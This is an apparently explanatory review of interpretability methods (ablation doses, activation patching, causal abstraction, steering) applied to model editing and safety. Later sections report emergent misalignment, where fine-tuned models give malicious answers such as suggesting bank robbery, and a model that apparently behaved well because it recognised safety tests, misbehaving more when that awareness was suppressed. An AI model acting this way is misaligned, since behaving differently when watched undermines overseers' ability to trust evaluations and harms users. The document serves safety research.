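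Rushing and Nanda also discuss a more speculative idea, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer refines a running guess at the next token. If the head that would have copied a name is missing, the signal that a name is needed remains in the residual stream, and a later head can respond to it. They report supporting evidence that backup name movers start copying names when they receive the input that the name movers normally get. However, some basic kinds of heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, don't seem to benefit from repair at all, which is evidence against the hypothesis.

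### The dose axis

Given anti-erasure, much of what looks like a response to damage may be ordinary behavior with a different input. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested this in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* by weakening a signal in steps. A single ablation gives only one data point, so it can't distinguish a part that switches on after a loss from one that always responds in proportion to its input.

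Ahmad and colleagues asked four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the asserted fact, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". In every model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict.

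Let a be a core neuron's normal value on a statement and m the midpoint between that value and its value on the partner. If a researcher sets the neuron to v, the dose is

λ = (v − m) / (a − m)

Suppose the neuron is at 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so m is 4. On the true statement, leaving it at 6 gives λ = 1, the intact signal. Setting it to 4 gives λ = 0, which carries no information about truth. Setting it to 2 gives λ = −1, the full signal for the opposite verdict.

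On the true statement, zeroing the neuron gives λ = −2, which reverses the signal and doubles its strength instead of removing it. On the false statement, zeroing gives λ = 2, which doubles the neuron's normal signal. If the two values had been 6 and 5, zeroing would have produced a dose of −11 on the true statement. Mean ablation and swapping in values from random prompts also produce doses that vary from prompt to prompt, so a researcher who applies the same ablation to every prompt may remove very different amounts of signal.

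### Counterweights and relays

To find out what a later neuron does at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They set the core to the dose and recorded the model's margin, which is the score for the right verdict minus the score for the wrong one.
2. They replaced the later neuron's activation with its value on the partner statement, measured with the core at the corresponding dose there.
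3. They recorded the margin again and subtracted it from the first one. The difference E is the neuron's contribution: positive if it supports the right verdict and negative if it opposes it.

They found that E follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the neuron contributes when the core carries no signal, and γ is how strongly the neuron responds to the core. A neuron with a positive γ is a relay, which passes on the core's signal, and one with a negative γ is a counterweight, whose contribution rises as the core's signal falls.

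A counterweight with own = 1 and γ = −3 contributes 1 − 3 = −2 in the intact model, +1 at λ = 0 and +4 at full inversion. If the core contributes 10λ, the two together give 10 − 2 = 8 in the intact model and 0 + 1 = 1 at λ = 0, a fall of 7. The fall would have been 10 if the counterweight's contribution had stayed at −2.

The neuron was opposing the core all along, and removing the core's signal ended that opposition. Own and γ are the same in the intact model and at λ = 0. Comparing only these two cases would show the neuron changing from harmful to helpful, which could suggest that a reserve had become active. A true reserve would stay near −2 while the signal weakened and rise only when the signal was nearly gone. At λ = ½, the law predicts −0.5 and the reserve account predicts about −2.

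Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, using 478 to 598 pairs of statements per model, before running doses of ½ and −½. At the new doses, the lines' predictions missed by a median of 9% of each unit's range and explained between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model. Of the 81 later directions they tested, mostly single neurons, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. In Gemma, one counterweight lowered the margin on true statements by 1.42 in the intact model and raised it by 0.47 at full inversion.

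Ahmad and colleagues then returned to GPT-2 small and the task on which Wang and colleagues had discovered backup heads. They used two name-mover heads as the core and tested the ten later heads in the published circuit. Seven followed the law, including five of the seven backup name movers, and all seven were counterweights. The strongest by far was a negative name mover. The second negative name mover did not respond linearly at first, because it received much of the core's signal through the strongest one. When they controlled the strongest head as well, the second one's response became linear.

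### How far the dose law reaches

The linear law holds only between the intact signal and its full inversion. At stronger doses the responses level off, so the law overestimates them. Zero ablation is often one of these stronger doses, and in those cases the law can't predict the size of the effect.

Even within the range, the line is an approximation. Joining the measured points on either side of a held-out dose predicted the result at that dose better than the line did, and so did a gentle curve. But the curvature is small, and the results make it unlikely that any neuron stays idle until the core fails.

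Ahmad and colleagues used the weights to choose their 81 directions, all of which promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong", so the ratio of 52 to 16 is not evidence about the model as a whole. They also studied only a single answer token in the four larger models, so the law may not hold for a paragraph of instructions.

Their evidence doesn't fully support their claim that self-repair has one explanation. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the change in the neurons they checked, but they had moved the core's signal toward its opposite instead of deleting it. They acknowledge that deletion can shorten the residual stream, in which case the effect that Rushing and Nanda measured is real and separate.

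A negative slope also does not rule out iterative inference. If a name mover leaves a signal that the name has been copied, and a later head copies less in proportion to that signal, the later head will also look like a counterweight. "Counterweight" describes how a component's contribution changes, and some counterweights support the right answer even in the intact model. The case for released opposition is strongest for counterweights that oppose the right answer in the intact model, like the Gemma neuron.

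The Sprague effect also depends on an opposition that exists before the damage, but its effect is reversed. In the cats, the substantia nigra keeps inhibiting the colliculus after the cortex is gone, so the first lesion reduces the behavior by more than the cortex itself contributed, and only a second lesion restores the behavior. A counterweight takes its opposing signal from the core, so deleting the core also removes the opposition and reduces the behavior by less than the core itself contributed.

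### Relearning a pruned concept

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied what happens when training continues after damage. They trained small language models to label the names of people, places and organizations in text. They then ranked all the neurons by how differently they responded to location names and to other words, and set the weights of the top half to zero.

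In DistilBERT, a model with 66 million parameters, this damage lowered the labeling score from 0.937 to 0.034, where 1 is perfect. The score recovered to 0.915 after two more passes through the training data and to 0.928 after eight. The neurons most sensitive to location names had been concentrated in the last layer, but after retraining they were most common two layers earlier. Neurons that took over the concept had usually responded to something similar before. One originally responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two passes it also responded to "Damascus", and after eight, "Bronze" was again among its strongest triggers, alongside "Maltese" and "Malaysian".

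The speed is less striking than it looks, because the retraining taught the models the same task again and the original training had taken only three passes. The experiment therefore doesn't show that DistilBERT had kept hidden knowledge of locations, since half a network may be enough to relearn the task from labeled examples.

The ranking of neurons is also open to question. In DistilGPT2, pruning the half of the neurons most sensitive to location names lowered the score from 0.434 to 0.385, while pruning a random half lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. Lo and colleagues regard the random result as expected, but it suggests that the neurons they selected were not the most important to this model's performance. When a concept appears to move after such pruning, other neurons may already have represented part of it.

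Still, pruning half the neurons did not prevent these models from regaining the ability within a few passes of training. Unwanted knowledge can return in the same way, including hazardous knowledge after unlearning.

### Disabling one part of a model

Because of self-repair, a part's direct effect is a poor predictor of what an edit to that part will do. This is another reason to test an edit by ablating the part in exactly the way the edit will disable it, since the result then includes the repair. But repair varies so much between prompts that an average can hide failures. For example, an edit has not removed the danger if it makes a dangerous answer much less likely on nine prompts but leaves it just as likely on a tenth.

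The engineer might then disable the parts that compensate. This is necessary when two heads can each do the whole job, but it may achieve little when the compensating part is a counterweight. In the example above, deleting the core's signal lowers the total from 8 to 1, and then deleting the counterweight lowers it to 0. If the engineer deletes the counterweight first, the total rises from 8 to 10, which makes a dangerous behavior stronger. So the engineer needs to know what a part contributes both in the intact model and after the first edit.

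Testing a model with fixed weights cannot show whether it will relearn the removed behavior when the developer updates it or, if its weights are public, when someone else trains it. The developer would have to retrain a copy and test it for the behavior. If the behavior comes back, different neurons may now be producing it, so the developer should locate it again before making another edit.

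## Patching evidence: what swapping activity between runs shows

Ablating a part removes everything it contributes on a prompt, but activation patching can change one piece of information and leave the rest alone. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Zeroing one of its MLP layers might ruin the answer because the layer identifies the landmark, or because it registers that the text is in English or that a place should come next. The prompt "The Louvre is in" is also in English and should also be followed by a place, so copying the layer's activation from that prompt into a run on the Colosseum prompt mainly changes the information about the landmark.

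### Measuring the effect of a patch

The researcher patches one part at a time and compares the model's scores for "Rome" and "Paris" with those from an unpatched run on the Colosseum prompt. Let d be the score for "Rome" minus the score for "Paris". A common measure of the patch's effect is

effect = 1 − d(patched) / d(original)

If d falls from 4 to 1, the effect is 75%. At 100% the two answers are tied, and above 100% "Paris" scores higher. A patch can therefore have a large effect without changing the answer.

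The choice of prompts determines what the researcher can find. Patching between the Colosseum prompt and its Italian translation locates parts that represent the language. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" locates parts that distinguish the two people, but misses any part that only registers that the answer should be a country. If an engineer patches between a request for a toxin recipe and a request for a soap recipe, the results may show where the model distinguishes toxins from soap, but they would not show which parts write out the steps, although the dangerous answer needs those parts too. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a patching result applies only to the kinds of prompts tested, so on its own it supports only claim 1.

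### Breaking a good run and restoring a bad one

Researchers usually call the prompt that produces the behavior "clean" and the other "corrupted". Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run to see whether the behavior breaks. Denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run to see whether the behavior returns. Causal tracing, which researchers have used to locate facts, is a form of denoising. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) offers both methods for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. It recommends noising to find the parts that must be intact, and denoising to find the parts that can flip the reward model's preference on their own.

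The two methods can give opposite results on the same parts. Suppose that in two circuits, heads A and B both feed a later part that produces the answer. That part needs only one of the heads in the first circuit but both in the second.

| Circuit | Break A or B alone | Restore A or B alone |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | The answer survives | The answer returns |
| Both heads are needed | The answer is lost | The answer stays lost |

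If either of two heads, A and B, can produce the answer alone, corrupting just one has no visible effect, as with ablation. A researcher who used only noising, one head at a time, would therefore miss both heads. Restoring A in a corrupted run brings the answer back in this circuit because one working head is enough. In a circuit that needs both heads, restoring A alone fails because B is still corrupted.

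Denoising can therefore find each of three interchangeable heads with a single patch, although ablating them one or two at a time misses all three. But suppose a model can reach an answer through heads A and B together, or through heads D and E together. Ablating A leaves the route through D and E intact, and restoring A without B doesn't restore the answer. Ablation and denoising both miss all four heads when applied to one head at a time.

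Restoring a part can also hide how much it depends on other parts. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words to predict "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its saved activation from the clean run already includes the head's contribution. Restoring the head alone does not, because the word "Peace" is still missing. An engineer could wrongly conclude that only the neuron matters, even though breaking either one stops the prediction.

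Researchers identify a whole circuit by repeating such tests across the network. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) automates this. Its method starts at the output, patches each incoming connection to see which ones matter, and then repeats the process for the components those connections come from. Because it inserts corrupted activations, it can miss one of two routes that substitute for each other.

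### Patching along one direction

If a concept corresponds to a direction, researchers can patch only the component of an activation that lies along it. If h is the activation in the current run, s the activation in the other run and v a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

h′ = h + (s·v − h·v)v

Researchers often find the direction v with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains v until the patch changes the model's output as intended. The training rewards the right output regardless of how the patch produces it.

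Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show with a tiny network why this can mislead. The network receives a number x and has three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x). Its output is

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

so it simply returns x. The third unit carries the signal. The first also contains x, but it is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output, but it is dormant, meaning that it is 0 on every input.

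Suppose the current input is 1 and the other run's input is 5. Copying the third unit changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5. Patching instead along the direction halfway between the first two units, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, changes the hidden values to (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2·2 + 1 = 5. The first unit's value differs between the inputs, and the patch transfers this difference to the second unit, which the network never normally uses. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion because the patch creates a new route to the output while appearing to have found where the network stores x.

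An edit based on this direction would be fragile. If an engineer removes the direction from the activations when x is 5, the hidden values become (2.5, −2.5, 5) and the output is 0. The edit appears to have worked, but only because the second unit now contributes −5, which cancels the 5 still coming from the third. Anything that later disturbed the second unit would make the output nonzero again. If the engineer instead sets the first two units to zero, the output stays at 5.

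### The illusion in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The task requires identifying which name came first, and earlier research had suggested that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little to this. DAS nevertheless found a direction in that MLP with an effect of 46.7% on the measure above. Replacing the whole MLP activation had an effect of −8%, slightly strengthening the model's prediction of the right name.

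Most of the direction's effect depended on a component that does not reach later layers. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activation space have no effect on its output. When the researchers removed the component in those dimensions, the effect fell to 13.5%.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) also succeeded in the residual stream after layer 8. The direction it found had an effect of 140.7%, and still had one of 127.5% after a comparable removal. The paper recommends searching there because every earlier contribution at that token position must pass through the stream, so none can bypass the patch.

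Makelov and colleagues also show that some fact edits are nearly equivalent to patches that produce this illusion, which could explain why an edit can work in a layer that does not store the fact. They object to inferring from an edit's success that the layer stored the fact, but not to the edit itself, since an edit is supposed to change the model.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They apply the removal test to the tiny network's third unit, which Makelov and colleagues had treated as truly carrying the signal. Part of that unit's direction also has no effect on the output, because a change in the third unit can cancel a change in the second. Without that part, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct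 answer too. Wu and colleagues argue that activations naturally vary in ways later layers ignore, so a direction with an ignored component can still describe the network faithfully.

Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The MLP direction changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of prompts, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They note that an effect of about 50% can be trivial, as when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. They also object that in a separate experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it would probably not work on any others.

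The probability example is a fair warning about the measure but fits this case poorly. GPT-2 small normally favors the right name by about 33 to 1, and halving the difference in scores would reduce that to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues note that three parts with effects of this size could reverse the answer. They also tested the GPT-2 direction on new names and sentence templates, so the objection about single facts does not apply here.

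Wu and colleagues are right that the removal test cannot identify an illusion by itself. A stronger reason to doubt the MLP direction is that Makelov and colleagues found an even more effective one after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. Since a random layer can contain such a direction, finding one in the trained layer is poor evidence of what that layer learned. Makelov and colleagues concede that the trained MLP might contain two signals that normally cancel out, but they think this is unlikely.

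The two groups agree more about where the information is than about terminology. Wu and colleagues also found the information about name order in the residual stream after layer 8, where their patch produced the intended answer 70% of the time, and found almost none in the MLP. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, later became a co-author of the published version of the original paper. The dispute remains over whether a direction that works through a normally unused route is a discovery about the network or something the patch created. An engineer who wants to remove a behavior needs to find the route the model normally uses.

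### Testing a whole explanation

Causal abstraction uses patches to test an explanation of the whole computation. The researcher writes a simple causal model, changes one of its variables, makes the corresponding change in the network, and checks whether the causal model and the network give the same output.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a simple model with four inputs, each 0 or 1. One variable records whether the first two inputs match, another whether the last two match, and the output is 1 if these two variables are equal. In a small neural network that implements the model, a pair of hidden neurons represents the first variable. The two neurons have equal values exactly when the first two inputs match.

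On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the first pair matches and the last pair does not, so the output is 0. On 1, 0, 0, 0, the first pair does not match. If we move the first variable's value from the second input to the first, neither pair counts as matching, so the two variables are equal and the simple model's output becomes 1. Copying the activity of the two corresponding neurons from the second run to the first should also change the network's output to 1. Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs and report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on which the network's output matches the simple model's.

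High accuracy is better evidence than a single successful patch because the explanation has to predict many results. But *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between the two models does not by itself show where the network represents each variable. To show that, researchers also have to assign each variable its own part of the network, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that such assignments are not unique.

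### Many circuits in one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested how many explanations can fit the same network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough that they could test every possible circuit by running it with the rest of the network removed.

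They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they found an average of 535.8 ways to interpret its neurons as logical operations, such as "and" and "or", that were consistent with the neurons' activations. This gives 45,543 explanations in total, most of them incompatible with each other. They also started with two candidate algorithms and searched for places where the network might implement them. Both algorithms fitted, with 159 perfect assignments in total.

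The median number of explanations found by starting with circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. Training a network to compute several logical functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions.

Language models are very different from these networks, and nobody can list all their circuits. Méloux and colleagues accept this limitation but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models should show why. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

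An engineer doesn't need to choose between some of these alternatives, such as two interpretations of the same neurons that lead to the same prediction about deleting them. Other differences matter more. Suppose parts P and Q can together produce a dangerous answer, and so can Q and R. Deleting Q would disable both circuits, but a researcher who has found only the first might delete P and leave the second intact.

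### When any algorithm fits any network

To test for variables spread across many neurons, researchers convert the activations into new coordinates with a function called an alignment map, swap some of those coordinates between runs, and convert back. DAS normally limits the map to rotations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without such a limit, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs it, which makes the test meaningless.

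The proof assumes, among other things, that every layer preserves enough information to identify the input and has some activation that produces each possible output. A sufficiently complicated map can then compute from the activations what the algorithm would output after a swap, and return an activation that makes the network produce that output. Because the map itself computes the algorithm's output, we can't learn anything from the match about how the network computes.

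The experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that could not perform the task. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and sentences like the one about Mary and John. With nonlinear maps, a simple algorithm for choosing the name reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights. In the largest model, an eight-layer map gave almost perfect accuracy throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's own performance more closely.

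Philosophers have faced a similar problem. According to Geiger and colleagues, early accounts held that a physical system implements a computation if some mapping connects the system's states to the computation's. Many philosophers came to think this was too permissive because of "triviality arguments".

### Which reply is enough for an edit

One response is to allow only simple maps. This rules out a map that performs the computation itself, but a model may represent some information nonlinearly, and simple maps would miss it. Simple maps can also find structure that isn't in the model. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found this in *Parasite Features* with maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

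One test used the rule that a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject a plural one, as in "The woman next to the counter are". No competent English model follows this rule, but a model may have one direction that distinguishes men from women and another that controls whether the verb is plural. The map linked these two directions, so swapping gender information changed the verb.

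A more plausible explanation failed in the same way. A person adding 27 and 64 carries a one from 7 + 4. The researchers found a plane (a two-dimensional subspace) in Llama 3.1 8B that seemed to represent this carried digit, since swapping in its activity from another run could change the answer from 91 to 81. But when they removed the plane, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes left it at about 99.1%. The researchers acknowledge that self-repair could hide some of the damage, but removing the plane still didn't stop the model from adding correctly.

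Testing on new inputs catches a different error. Sutter and Minder's team trained a nonlinear map on one set of names and tested it on another. Its accuracy was low, so the map had not captured a general mechanism. Engineers should always make this check, since claim 2 depends on it. But false explanations can still pass, as the maps in *Parasite Features* and the MLP direction in GPT-2 did on held-out examples.

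A third response is to stop looking for a unique explanation and accept any that predicts what interventions will do. Méloux and colleagues discuss this as a pragmatic option, and Geiger and colleagues argue for judging explanations partly by how well they generalize and predict. This is the most useful standard for choosing an edit, if the predictions cover the edit itself. The plane in Llama predicted the results of swaps but not the result of deletion, so an engineer who plans to delete something needs an explanation tested on more than swaps between ordinary prompts.

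The engineer should instead use the explanation to predict what the planned edit will change and leave unchanged on new prompts, and then make the edit in a copy of the model. If two explanations both predict the results correctly, either is sufficient for claim 2 and for the behavior tested under claim 4. Claim 3 requires more, because the model could stop answering as predicted even if the edit only cancelled a signal, as in the tiny network, where the third unit still carried x.

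## Stimulation evidence: what steering a model shows

Patching copies an activation from another run, while steering pushes an activation along a chosen direction by a chosen amount, even to a value that no prompt would produce. The neuroscience counterpart of steering is microstimulation, which Hanks and colleagues used on LIP.

### Shifting a monkey's judgment of motion

In 1990, Salzman and colleagues used microstimulation to test whether monkeys rely on area MT when they judge motion. A cluster of MT neurons fires more when dots move in its preferred direction and less when they move the opposite way. *Playing the electric light orchestra* explains that the researchers recorded from such clusters and stimulated them while the monkeys judged which way dots were moving. The current shifted the monkeys' choices toward the cluster's preferred direction, even though only correct answers earned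 a drink.

The evidence about MT is unusually consistent because electrically stimulating the area affected monkeys' choices and silencing it made them much worse at judging motion. Stimulating LIP also affected choices, but silencing it gave conflicting results.

Still, the current was sufficient only while a trained monkey was looking at dots and the rest of its brain was working. The experiment also doesn't show which signal the current added, because many MT neurons respond to depth as well as direction. *Perceptual "Read-Out" of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT* reports on stimulation at 102 sites in three monkeys. The effect on direction judgments depended on how strongly the neurons at a site were tuned to depth, although the monkeys only had to judge direction.

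*A Causal Role for V5/MT Neurons Coding Motion-Disparity Conjunctions* used a display that can separate motion signals from depth signals. Two transparent sheets of dots move in opposite directions and together look like a rotating cylinder. The direction of the apparent rotation depends on which sheet is in front, so a current that only added "rightward" at every depth should leave the reported rotation unchanged, while one that added "rightward and near" should shift it. The paper concludes that neurons combining motion and depth influence what the monkey perceives.

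The same current can also have different effects in different tasks. *Causal contribution of optic flow signal in Macaque extrastriate visual cortex* describes a site in MSTd, another motion area, whose neurons preferred both clockwise rotation and rightward movement. Stimulating it biased the monkey toward "clockwise" in a rotation task and toward "rightward" in a movement task. A researcher who had used only the rotation task might have called it a rotation site.

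### Adding a direction to a model

To steer a language model, researchers first need a direction. They often collect two sets of examples that differ in one respect, such as flattering and plain answers, and average the activations at one layer over each set. The steering vector is the difference:

v = average(flattering) − average(plain)

While the model runs, they add this vector to the activation at that layer:

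h′ = h + αv

The number α is the strength, or dose. A positive α pushes the activation toward flattery and a negative one away from it. If the averages are (5, 2) and (1, 2), then v is (4, 0), and a dose of 0.5 adds (2, 0), which turns an activation of (1, 3) into (3, 3).

The vector contains everything that differs between the two sets. If the flattering answers are also longer, v may partly represent length, and steering with it may make answers longer as well as more flattering. Researchers therefore have to measure more than the target behavior at each dose, including whether the model can still write coherently and perform unrelated tasks.

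Researchers can also steer a model with a direction from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), but as with stimulation sites in brains, it is hard to predict which directions will work. In *Predicting the effect of micro-stimulation on macaque prefrontal activity*, Nejatbakhsh, Fumarola and colleagues (2024) write that the neurons at a good site must respond to something relevant, and exciting them must affect the rest of the brain. Researchers usually find sites that meet the second requirement by trial and error. The team instead recorded from 96 electrodes in resting monkeys and estimated how strongly each cluster of cells influenced the others. These estimates predicted which clusters would change most when the team stimulated one electrode, even after allowing for distance from that electrode.

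Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features in one model that both seemed to be about green. Suppressing one changed the model's answer about the color of grass from "green" to "red". Suppressing the other didn't change that answer, but it changed the model's answer about the hexadecimal code for green to the code for blue. The effects differed because the two features influence different later features, and only the second feeds into features for color codes.

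The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick the effective feature from each of the ten groups of similar-looking features. They scored its rankings from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst), where guessing would average 0.5. It scored 0.446 when it saw the texts that activate each feature and the words each one promotes, and 0.355 when it also saw the later features. Seeing the later features helped, but researchers still have to test a direction by steering with it.

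### Dose, overshoot and side effects

A single dose rarely suits every prompt. Suppose v has length 1, and an activation's component along v, h·v, is 4 on flattering answers and 0 on plain ones. A dose of −4 lowers the first to 0, as intended, but lowers the second to −4, a value the model may never produce on its own. Any change in behavior on plain answers could therefore come from overshoot. Removing the direction by projection avoids this because it subtracts only each activation's existing component along v.

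Steering can also have larger side effects than projection. Let w be the direction of another concept, also of length 1, and let c be the cosine between v and w. After steering, the reading along w is

h′·w = h·w + αc

So the other concept shifts by αc on every prompt, including prompts without flattery. If c is 0.1 and α is −4, the shift is −0.4. Projection would weaken a harmless signal of strength 4 along w by only 4c², or 0.04. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues propose in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* that training has a similar effect, in which strengthening one feature also strengthens nearby harmful ones in proportion to their similarity.

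Researchers often express steering strength as a fraction of the activation's usual length. At a strength of 0.4, steering adds a vector of length 40 to an activation of length 100. If the vector is perpendicular to the activation, the activation's length grows to about 108 and its direction turns by about 22 degrees. This is a large change, and the model may start writing nonsense before it shows the behavior of interest.

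A common control is to steer with random directions at the same strength. If they change the behavior just as much, the strength of the steering explains the result. If they have no effect, the direction matters, but its label could still be wrong, because a direction built from examples may overlap with several related concepts. Random directions barely overlap with anything the model uses, so a more demanding control is to steer with other meaningful directions, especially those close to the one under study.

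### Directions behind emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, specialized set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure computer code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When a user asked for ten quick ways to get money, the model first suggested robbing a bank.

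Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, searched for the internal change behind this behavior:

1. They trained an SAE with about 2.1 million features on a middle layer of GPT-4o's base model.
2. They ran 44 questions through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o toward each feature and looked for misaligned answers. In the final comparisons, they used the strongest dose that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less.
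4. They steered the fine-tuned models away from the most effective features to see whether the misalignment disappeared.

Ten of the 1,000 features had the largest effects. The strongest, which the team named "toxic persona", is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Steering toward it raised GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 57%, while steering toward the weakest of the ten raised it to 6%. The other 990 features had also become more active after fine-tuning but had less effect, so they are a better control than random directions.

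Steering the fine-tuned models away from the toxic persona also reduced their misalignment. Together, the two results are stronger evidence than either alone, because they suggest that the feature contributes to the misalignment from fine-tuning. But OpenAI reports that steering almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code and suppressed it less in the one trained on bad legal advice.

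The feature also doesn't reproduce everything fine-tuning does. On a separate set of questions, models fine-tuned on incorrect advice gave factually wrong answers 61% to 92% of the time. GPT-4o steered toward the toxic persona did so 0% of the time, although it often recommended illegal acts. No single feature matched any fine-tuned model's full pattern of behavior. Several features may act together, or part of the change may lie outside the features the team examined.

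In December 2025, Tom Dupré la Tour instead examined the features whose activity had fallen. According to OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, adding back the feature whose activity had fallen most brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. The post calls this feature the "assistant persona", and it is especially active at the start of the assistant's replies. Many of the features that restored good behavior this way caused little misalignment when subtracted from the original GPT-4o.

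The post concludes that misaligned personas drive the misbehavior, while assistant features protect against it. But if an edit stops a behavior by adding a direction, that doesn't show that losing the direction caused the behavior. A strong enough push toward ordinary, helpful answers might suppress many kinds of misconduct with different causes.

### How general the shared direction is

Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that a direction taken from one misaligned model also suppressed misalignment in models fine-tuned on other data. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports that fine-tuning on different narrow tasks also changes the weights in similar directions, and that models partway between two of these fine-tuned models remain harmful.

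In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found moderate to high overlap between how fine-tuning shifted activations on the training prompts and how it shifted them on the questions used to test for misalignment. But they could also predict how well aligned the answers would be after fine-tuning from activations recorded before it, so the outcome depends on the original model as well as on the bad examples.

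*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives more reason for skepticism. In its experiments, misalignment depended heavily on minor properties of the training data, and there was only limited evidence for stable internal signatures. Differences in answer length explained much of why a few good examples seemed to realign the models almost immediately. When the answers were similar in length, the models could be misaligned and realigned repeatedly.

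This is a good reason to doubt that one direction will identify misalignment in every model and dataset. It weakens the steering results in GPT-4o less, because Wang and colleagues intervened on the direction and saw the behavior both increase and decrease. They also reduced misalignment from 17.7% to 0.1% by fine-tuning on 120 examples of secure code, but they tested the model immediately afterward, so the result does not establish that the change would survive further training.

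### Persona vectors

In 2025, Chen and colleagues developed a method that automatically finds directions for character traits, called persona vectors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. It uses the description to obtain contrasting responses, and the vector is again the difference between their average activations.

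Researchers can measure activations along a persona vector to monitor whether a trait is becoming stronger, or steer with a negative α to suppress a trait that fine-tuning has introduced. Researchers later built ten such vectors, one for each end of the five traits in a standard personality model, and combined them to control several traits at once.

Combining vectors that overlap can move the activation further than intended. If two vectors of length 1 have a cosine of 0.5, adding each at a strength of 2 moves the activation by 2 + 2 × 0.5 = 3 along either one. Someone who had chosen a safe strength for each trait separately would then exceed both. The automatic method also doesn't guarantee that a vector represents only the trait in its description, so the vector needs the same controls as a hand-built direction.

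### Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves differently because it recognizes them. Anthropic faced this problem when it audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release in 2025. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) summarizes the results from the model's system card, the developer's report on its safety tests. The model misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but said in more than 80% of them that it suspected a test.

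Anthropic's researchers built directions that they thought represented this suspicion, some from contrasting pairs of sentences as simple as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They then steered the model away from these directions and repeated the test. The model voiced suspicion less often. With some directions it misbehaved in up to 8 or 9% of cases, though in most settings the rate was between 0 and 5%. Steering with random directions affected neither measure.

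Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* treats this as a case where interpretability fixed a broken evaluation. In its account, Sonnet 4.5 had deliberately chosen the most ethical action in order to pass. According to Henry, Anthropic's researchers had a milder interpretation. They thought that recognizing a test had mostly reminded the model of its principles, and they noted that even the steered model did no worse than its predecessor, which misbehaved about 11% of the time.

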